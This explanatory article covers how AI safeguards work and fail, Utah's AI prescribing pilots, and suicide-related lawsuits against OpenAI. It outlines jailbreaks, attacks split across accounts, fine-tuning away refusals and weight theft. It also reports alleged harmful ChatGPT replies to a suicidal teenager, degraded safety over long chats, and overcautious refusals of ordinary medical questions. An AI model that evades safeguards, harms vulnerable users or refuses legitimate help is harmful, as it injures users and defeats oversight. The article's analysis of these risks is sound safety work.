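# Deciding What Safeguards an AI System Needs, and Who Checks Them

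## What a safeguard is and what it means for one to be adequate

An AI safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or severity of harm from an AI system. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse certain questions, checking customers' identities, and securing the computers that hold the system. Before a company releases or uses an AI system, someone has to decide which safeguards it needs and whether they are adequate. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than manufacturers, sets how often a catastrophic failure may occur, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can write software, explain chemistry and give personal advice, have mostly set their own standards. They publish these as safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities they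 test for and the protections they will add if they find them.

In 2025, several developers released new AI models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries guided the report.

### The kinds of safeguard

Product-safety standards rank protections by how hard they are to defeat. A designer should first remove the hazard from the product, then add guards, and rely on warnings and instructions last. This order is a poor fit for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because removing the hazard is the step developers can do least reliably.

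The obvious way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model is to leave it out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes difficulties with this approach in its report on mitigations. Pathogen research that could help an attacker also helps vaccine developers. A model can piece together a dangerous procedure from harmless parts. A user can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into a prompt or training the model further. Ziosi and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better on complex scientific knowledge than on simple tendencies such as toxicity.

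So developers also train the model to refuse. They show it examples of declined requests, or reward the answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. This handles the ordinary case of a plainly dangerous request. But refusal training changes how the model responds and leaves most of its knowledge in place. A jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, can draw out that knowledge by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Anyone who can retrain the model may need only a few dozen harmful examples to undo the refusals. One public competition cited by Ziosi and colleagues gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Developers can patch each weakness as it appears, but the model may then refuse ordinary medical questions.

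A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It gives an attacker a second system to fool, and some classifiers can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's classifiers withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests in a whole domain. Classifiers use computing time and add delay. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the simplest kind, a language model instructed to flag harmful text, tends to miss a task that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces or spread over several accounts.

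Monitoring can catch some of what a classifier misses, because staff can search the logs for patterns that no single conversation reveals. It lowers risk only if someone responds in time, for instance by ending a session or banning the account. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software does, but they work slowly and have to read private conversations. Bans can shut out researchers who probe a model to make it safer, and a banned user can open another account unless the company verifies identities.

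Access limits control who can use a model and what the model can reach. A company can start with a small vetted group, or reserve a less restricted version for verified medical researchers. It can also run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no network access, and require human approval before the model executes code. These limits keep the model useful to the people who most need it, but they exclude legitimate users without credentials, and a vetted customer can still misuse the system or let a password leak.

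Classifiers, monitoring, bans and access limits all run on the company's servers. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run it elsewhere without those protections. A thief could also retrain it until it stopped refusing. Theft of the weights therefore defeats most other safeguards. The evaluation group METR found commitments to secure the weights in eleven of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Securing the weights does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. Developers who publish their weights give up the server-side protections.

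### Why layers help less than they seem to

Because each of these measures can fail, developers combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. The glossary of the 2026 edition defines the strategy as layers of "independent safeguards", and nearly all of the benefit depends on the safeguards being independent.

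Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets through all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. But if every miss is due to the same technique, that technique gets past all three layers, and 1 attack in 10 gets through, the same as with one layer.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose 2% of attacks use a technique that defeats all three layers, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing the layers separately gives the same results as before. Yet about 1 attack in 49 now succeeds, roughly twenty times as many as under full independence. Once other attackers copy the technique, its share will rise above 2%, and each layer will miss more than the 10% that testers measured.

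Developers can easily build the same weakness into more than one safeguard by accident. Some use a second instance of the same model as the classifier, and a disguised request that fools one copy may well fool the other. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards together as well as separately. Separate tests can show where each safeguard is weak, but not whether they share a weakness.

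### The cost of catching rare events

Stricter safeguards also block people who mean no harm. In another invented example, users send a model a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. On average it stops 9.9 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) for each harmful request stopped.

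Harmful requests are so rare that false positives far outnumber them, even though both error rates seem low. Catching more than 99% of harmful requests would barely help. To get down to one false positive per harmful request, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless requests from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

Adding a second check on the requests the classifier flags takes fewer resources. If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the classifier's, it reduces the 10,000 false positives to about 100 and still catches an average of 9.8 of the 10 harmful requests. But if both checks flag virology terms, the virologist is still blocked. How many such users a developer should turn away to stop one attack depends on how bad the attack would be, so it can't be determined from the classifier's properties alone.

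### Four choices behind the word "adequate"

Calling safeguards adequate means claiming that the residual risk, which remains once they are in place, is low enough. This claim means little until someone has chosen which harms count, how much residual risk is acceptable, what to compare it with, and what evidence is sufficient. Engineers and drug regulators also make these choices, but each choice is harder for a general-purpose model.

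A safety review of a bridge or a drug can start from its intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, so its reviewers have to imagine what strangers will do with it. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the possible misuses. Companies concentrate on a few routes to catastrophe, chiefly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent get less emphasis, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can therefore have good protection against one harm and poor protection against another. There is also no agreed way to combine the risks, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

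Other industries put numbers on how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Company frameworks for AI typically contain no such figures and rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Ability is only a stand-in for risk, because risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and what other obstacles they face.

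Adversaries are one reason it is hard to give a yearly probability that a safeguard will fail. Unlike the wind acting on a bridge, attackers look for weak points and post instructions for exploiting them. A jailbreak can go from unknown to public in a day, and the safeguard's failure rate can jump as a result. Estimating a yearly probability therefore requires predicting how ingenious attackers will be.

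Developers often estimate marginal risk, the extra risk relative to some baseline, but they disagree about the baseline. OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with the help available from 2021 tools, while Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. Other baselines include human performance, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. The same model can look dangerous compared with 2021 tools but harmless compared with a competitor's recent model. A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk of the one before, the tenth carries 63% more risk than the starting point.

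A model can also gain abilities after release, unlike a drug, whose molecule stays the same even if new side effects appear. Users may discover better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further, so a test before release may understate what it will later do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore provides for a safety margin to allow for later gains in ability, incomplete testing and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out.

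Evaluators judge whether an AI safeguard is adequate using tests, simulated attacks and expert estimates, because they lack the long record of accidents and near misses that aviation has. The record is thin for the most serious AI harms, and there is none for a loss of human control over AI systems. By a common statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 failed attacks suggest that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks would succeed, and only if real attackers behave like the testers. To compensate, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have. Some also write a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, though it cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

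Policymakers may write useless rules if they act early, but waiting for better evidence may allow serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma".

### Rules, principles and process duties

A standard for developers can be written as a specific rule or a general principle. Lawyers have long drawn this distinction, and *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies it to frontier AI. For example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, and each requirement can sit at a different point on it.

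A rule tells a company in advance what it must do, and an inspector can check compliance quickly and cheaply. But whoever writes the rule has to know which behaviour reduces the risk, and experts disagree about this for frontier models. Rules also become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking or outright gaming. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions.

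A principle, such as a duty to take "reasonable care", lasts longer than a specific rule. It leaves the choice of safeguard to the people who know the system best and gives them a reason to invent better ones. But the company cannot be sure beforehand what will count as compliance, and enforcement costs more because a regulator or court has to examine each case. A company willing to take large risks may also interpret the principle too loosely.

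A duty to follow a process prescribes steps but not a result. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define dangerous capability thresholds. Schuett and colleagues do not put such duties in a separate category. They mention "management-based regulation" as one of several labels for less specific regulation, and add that scholars disagree about whether the labels differ in substance. A separate category is still useful in practice because an official can check that a company carried out a test and recorded its reasons without knowing which safeguard is best. However, a company can complete every step and still end up with poor protection. Process duties can also overlap with rules. The sample rule in *From Principles to Rules* requires developers to evaluate a frontier system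 for dangerous capabilities before release, but does not specify what should follow from the result.

Different people make the four choices under each form. Under a detailed rule, the rule-maker settles most of them in advance. Under a principle, the company makes them first, and a regulator or judge may remake them after something has gone wrong. Under a process duty, the company typically still makes them but has to write them down, so outsiders can dispute them.

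Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. Their case assumes that developers know more than regulators about which safety practices work. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which they say favours tighter rules or considerable oversight. Their approach therefore depends on supervisors who can tell a good safeguard from a bad one, but they concede that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. American nuclear regulation moved the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, but its regulators began with more relevant expertise than the industry had.

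## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: protections for one narrow task

Regulators can write exact rules for an AI system if its job is narrow enough. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began using AI to prescribe acne medicine to adults in Utah. Utah is the first American state to let software do this without a doctor writing the prescription, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The software may choose among eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

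Patients pay about $5 a month for an app, answer questions about their health and photograph their faces. The software scores the acne from clear to severe, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The state also set "hard stops" in advance, for which the software must block the request or pass it to a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists them, including age under 18, pregnancy, breastfeeding, organ impairment and severe acne. The software may never prescribe oral drugs such as isotretinoin (Accutane).

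Physicians check less of the work as the pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month, as well as every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement. To leave the first stage, Nolla must show that physicians agreed with the software at least 95% of the time and that it missed no hard stop. A severe adverse event at any later point returns the pilot to full physician review.

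### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already tried staged review on a larger set of drugs. Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but the AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. It limits the AI to 192 listed medicines, most of them for long-term conditions and none of them controlled substances.

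A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software compares the name and dose with pharmacy dispensing records held by the Surescripts network. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, a physician takes over.

The original plan had physicians approve renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then sample 5–10% a month. Under that plan, if most of the first 250 patients took common blood-pressure pills, a rarely used drug could have moved to the second stage before a physician had checked any renewals of it. Utah has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. The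 contract also listed things to measure, such as how often physicians agreed with the software, but set no pass marks, so these terms were less strict than Nolla's 95% requirement.

### The waiver, and who can withdraw it

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", in which the state promises not to enforce particular rules against one company. Lawyers usually call this a regulatory sandbox. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign, and for these pilots that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement runs for up to 12 months, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

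The promise applies only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. If it renewed a drug outside its list, the state could act against it for practising without a licence, as it could against anyone else. Because the safety plan is a condition of the waiver, Utah doesn't need a new law to enforce it.

Either the office or the company can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, but the state's medical licensing board cannot. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), replying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The federal Food and Drug Administration might also have a claim to intervene, but Becker's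 Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the agency declined to comment when the pilot began.

Patients keep their right to sue. Companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims, and every prescription bears a licensed physician's name. It is less clear how much that name protects patients. The office tells the public that licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged, but in Doctronic's contract the licensing division agreed not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who only lends a name to a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Such a physician could still be sued, but no one knows how a court would divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled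 the company's responsibility, mostly because no one had yet asked them to decide it.

Doctronic's terms of service made things worse for patients by denying any liability for malpractice and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. More than six months after signing the contract, state officials proposed in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that renewals drop the denial and lift the cap. The office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

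Texas, Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would allow AI developers waivers of up to ten years, which is a long time to rely on a safety plan written for the first version of a product.

### What the review stages can prove

If the software makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The same rule of thumb applies to failed attacks on a safeguard.

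| Cases with no serious error | Where the number comes from | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic's first stage, per medicine group | 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla's first two stages together | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | Needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |

One serious error among Nolla's 500 patients would raise the bound from 0.6% to about 0.95%. Reaching 30,000 cases without a serious error would take far longer than the pilot's first two stages. Once physicians review only 10% of prescriptions, the software would have to issue nearly 300,000 before they had checked 30,000.

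Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on how much harm an error can do, so a review plan that is more than enough for one drug can be much too short for another. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects of its creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's list includes two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and missing a sign of internal bleeding can be fatal. Reviewing 250 cases without finding a serious error can't rule out an error rate of 1.2%, which would mean 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals.

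The bound also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. People who volunteer to get medicine from an AI may be healthier than average, or better at describing their conditions. The office acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among Doctronic's users. The cases also aren't all independent. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come straight back to renew a second or third drug. If 100 people account for 250 renewals, one patient who misdescribes their health may produce several bad renewals, and the sample holds less information than 250 independent renewals would.

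The software also has to stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some of its referrals too cautious. That may well help patients, but the clean cases collected before such a change are evidence about the old version, so strictly the count should start again.

If the reviewing physicians notice only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles, to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. They cannot see some errors because they judge each case from what the software collected. If it never asked about fainting, a patient's fainting spell won't appear in the record. One critic in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the software cannot take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can.

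Doctronic's approval rate for its first five months depends on whether a second physician's approvals count. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. Including approvals by either physician raised the rate to 97%. But as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. Doctronic would meet the 95% threshold that Utah set for Nolla only if the second physician's approvals were included.

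The two physicians often disagreed with each other, so an agreement rate partly reflects differences between doctors. Nolla could also reach 95% with five disagreements in its first 100 cases, whether those concerned a slightly weaker cream or a missed pregnancy. The separate requirement of no missed hard stops does more to protect patients. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in internal tests. Ten thousand cases without a serious error would lower the bound on the serious error rate to 0.03%, but an agreement rate doesn't show how many of the disagreements were serious.

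### What critics said, and what Utah changed

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that AI practising medicine alone should meet the same very high standards as humans, and that he doubted it could. Wenus answered for Nolla that the medicines are low-risk and that pharmacies already sell some of them without a prescription. This is a fair reply about acne creams, but it would not apply to the wider range of medical decisions the company hopes to automate.

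Physicians also worried that people with addictions might manipulate the renewal software. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead it. About three months into the pilot, the office responded on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops blocked access to controlled substances. The first claim doesn't address the testers' findings, since they were not imitating typical users. The second is stronger because people who lie to the software have much less to gain if they can't get controlled substances, and they are usually the ones most at risk.

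The hardest dispute was over medical records. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but not that a blood test came back abnormal or that a hospital doctor wanted the patient to stop taking the drug. Critics objected that Doctronic was renewing drugs without a full record. The office replied in its May memorandum that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often do the same, and that strictly requiring a full record would hold the AI to a higher standard. Such a requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, because by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

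The state chose a baseline here, and its own memorandum gives reasons to doubt that choice. A pharmacist can see and question the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The office conceded that exchanging text messages doesn't replace either of these, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It still recommended a mild rule, under which Doctronic would urge patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and would note why any patients declined.

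The office proposed stricter terms for the riskier drugs. The software would ask about bruising, bleeding and recent procedures before each refill of a blood thinner, and would send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. A physician would also have to see the patient after about 90 days. Utah has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

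The medical board also gained some influence. Its members learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started. Nolla, however, met with the board before getting approval, and a physician the board chose now oversees the prescription reviews.

### Why Utah could write the rules down

These corrections were possible because it was clear to everyone what was in dispute. Nolla's software does one task and can prescribe only eight medicines, so a clinician can consider what would happen if the wrong patient got each one. The state can define the worst mistakes beforehand and count them. For example, any prescription for a pregnant patient is a missed hard stop, regardless of why the software issued it. Utah could also use an existing professional standard, because doctors already follow established guidelines for treating acne.

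This quickly gets harder, as Doctronic's pilot shows. Its list is about 24 times as long, and whether a renewal is safe can depend on a blood test result that the software never receives. Regulators could still remove flecainide by deleting it from the list, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such list.

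## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT will discuss almost anything, and some of its users tell it that they want to die. Safeguards against attackers may do little for these users, because the harm can develop over a long private conversation in which the user never tries to trick the model.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. They filed the case in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family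 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's answer that November. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The two accounts of the chats are compatible, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give a harmful reply elsewhere. The number of referrals is therefore weak evidence without the rest of the record.

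In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other Californian cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). A motion by the plaintiffs described eight of these cases, five of which concern deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, the oldest aged 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft faced about two dozen suits. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, and the claims about what ChatGPT did remain allegations.

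### Why long conversations are different

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, describes several layers of protection. Since early 2023 OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. ChatGPT referred Americans to 988, the national crisis line, and British users to Samaritans. Classifiers blocked replies that went against the training, and the app suggested a break during very long sessions.

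OpenAI then conceded that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the training should have prevented. The company also admitted that its classifiers, which back up that training, sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

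Many safety tests send a model one prompt, grade the reply and start again. Such tests can miss rare failures that a frequent user is likely to encounter. Suppose a model replies harmfully to 1 in 1,000 messages from people in distress, and each failure is independent. A test of 100 separate prompts has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but someone in distress who sends 1,000 messages over a few months has a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful reply.

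The failure rate can also rise as a conversation continues. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pressing for something harmful while another copy replied. A separate classifier judged each reply. Across three models, 85–100% of first replies were safe. The figure fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first.

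The decline continued even when the simulated user's messages became milder. One likely reason is that the model processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier concessions influence what it writes next. These percentages don't carry over to ChatGPT, because the experiment used open-weight models and requests about medical advice and weapons, and no human checked the classifications. A person in despair also behaves differently from a user with a fixed harmful goal. Still, the experiment supports OpenAI's account of the general problem.

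Some messages are dangerous only because of what came before them. Someone moving abroad might harmlessly ask for help with a goodbye letter, but the same request is alarming from someone who spoke of suicide an hour earlier. Testing single prompts can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the earlier conversation.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations. As Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic's approach uses a second AI model to play the user and react to each answer, and the tested model fails if any reply is inappropriate. This test is stricter, and longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. A 95% pass rate over 10 messages may therefore be much less impressive than the same rate over 100, so developers need to publish the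 conversation length with the score.

### What OpenAI measured

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, which it said applied its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI also updated its default model, GPT-5.

The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change substantially, because small differences in how it detects such rare conversations have a large effect on the totals.

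It also compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models:

| Test on suicide and self-harm | Earlier model | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | Previous GPT-5 | 91% met the desired behaviour, up from 77% |
| 630 responses to difficult conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired answers |
| Real conversations, estimated | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% fewer responses that fell short |

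OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so that the test would still have room to show improvement. The 91% result therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. The 65% fall in bad replies in real conversations is closer to what the public needs to know, but OpenAI gave no starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 30% to about 10%, or from 0.3% to about 0.1%.

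OpenAI also defined "desired behaviour", built the tests and reported the results. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, but those who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A high score therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's written guide, in an area where experts often disagree about the right reply. None of these tests measured what happened to users afterwards.

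For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate set of difficult cases and reported over 95% reliability. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. If this means the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate can't have been above 67%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. In that case, the 2026 test must have been much harder than the 2025 one, which had missed many failures.

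The 2026 update also added "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They help in cases where a user mentions suicide in one chat and then shows no sign of risk in the next, which ChatGPT could previously miss. They also mean that OpenAI holds notes on some users' worst moments. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes.

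Transluce, an outside nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated over 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in crisis. In its August 2026 results, newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. But they still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study*, 2026).

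Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 dialogues, then tested 25 models on them. The models generally recognised distress, but in about 35% of dialogues they offered no helpline or other resource, and they did worse in long conversations, according to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*. More than a year earlier, OpenAI had said that its models were built to refer people in crisis to help.

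### Refuse, refer, talk, alert or check age

Nobody in this dispute defends giving a suicidal person instructions for suicide, but there is disagreement about what else the chatbot should do. Refusing to discuss suicide is the easiest policy to test, and a model that always refused would get a perfect score for refusals. It would also turn away bereaved relatives, nurses, novelists, and suicidal people who may have told nobody else. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's November paper: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure."

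Referring users to a helpline intrudes little on their privacy and lets them decide whether to contact it. Anthropic shows users of its Claude chatbot a banner offering a call or chat with trained people, through a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Some people have contacted Crisis Text Line, an American text service, after a chatbot told them about it. Others will ignore the suggestion, however often they see it. If OpenAI's count in the *Raine* case is right, Adam saw such suggestions more than 100 times. A model that repeats the same number after every message may also convince a user that it isn't listening.

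A model that keeps talking can calm someone down and encourage them to contact a friend. This helps people who can't afford a therapist or who distrust hotlines. But the safeguards become less reliable as the conversation gets longer, and the person may become more dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, some of whom are also in the first group, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

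Alerting another person could save someone whom a helpline number would not. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to others, but did not refer self-harm cases to them, to respect users' privacy. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, are suing the company, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that it alerted neither them nor the authorities.

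The drawbacks of automatic alerts depend heavily on the number of false positives. Using OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%, consider a detector that catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 of a million weekly users and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so about seven in eight alerts would concern someone who was not at risk. Human reviewers could remove many of these false alerts, but only by reading the conversations.

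A mistaken alert does more damage than showing a helpline number unnecessarily. It could reveal a teenager's secrets to a parent who is part of the problem, or send police to the home of an adult who wanted to talk about grief. People who know that the chatbot may report them might also stop being honest with it. In 2025, OpenAI was exploring alerts to a contact the user chooses in advance. Such alerts would avoid many of these problems, at least for adults, but would not help people who never choose a contact.

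Age checks would let a company keep stricter rules and parental alerts for children while leaving adults more freedom. But a reliable check means collecting identity documents from everyone, and estimating age from behaviour will sometimes mistake adults for children or children for adults. Age checks would not have helped the three adults in the first five death cases. Knowing a user's age is not enough either. The Habibs allege that ChatGPT had Mathias's age and still discussed suicide with him in harmful ways.

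These drawbacks are a reason not to use the same response for everyone. Withholding instructions and offering a helpline have small enough drawbacks to be used even when the signs of risk are weak. Alerting someone else without the user's consent requires much stronger evidence of immediate danger, though a lower bar is easier to justify for a child than for an adult.

### What a court can decide

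The Raines rely on two main legal theories. Under strict product liability, a family has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Under negligence, the family has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a jury decides what reasonable care required.

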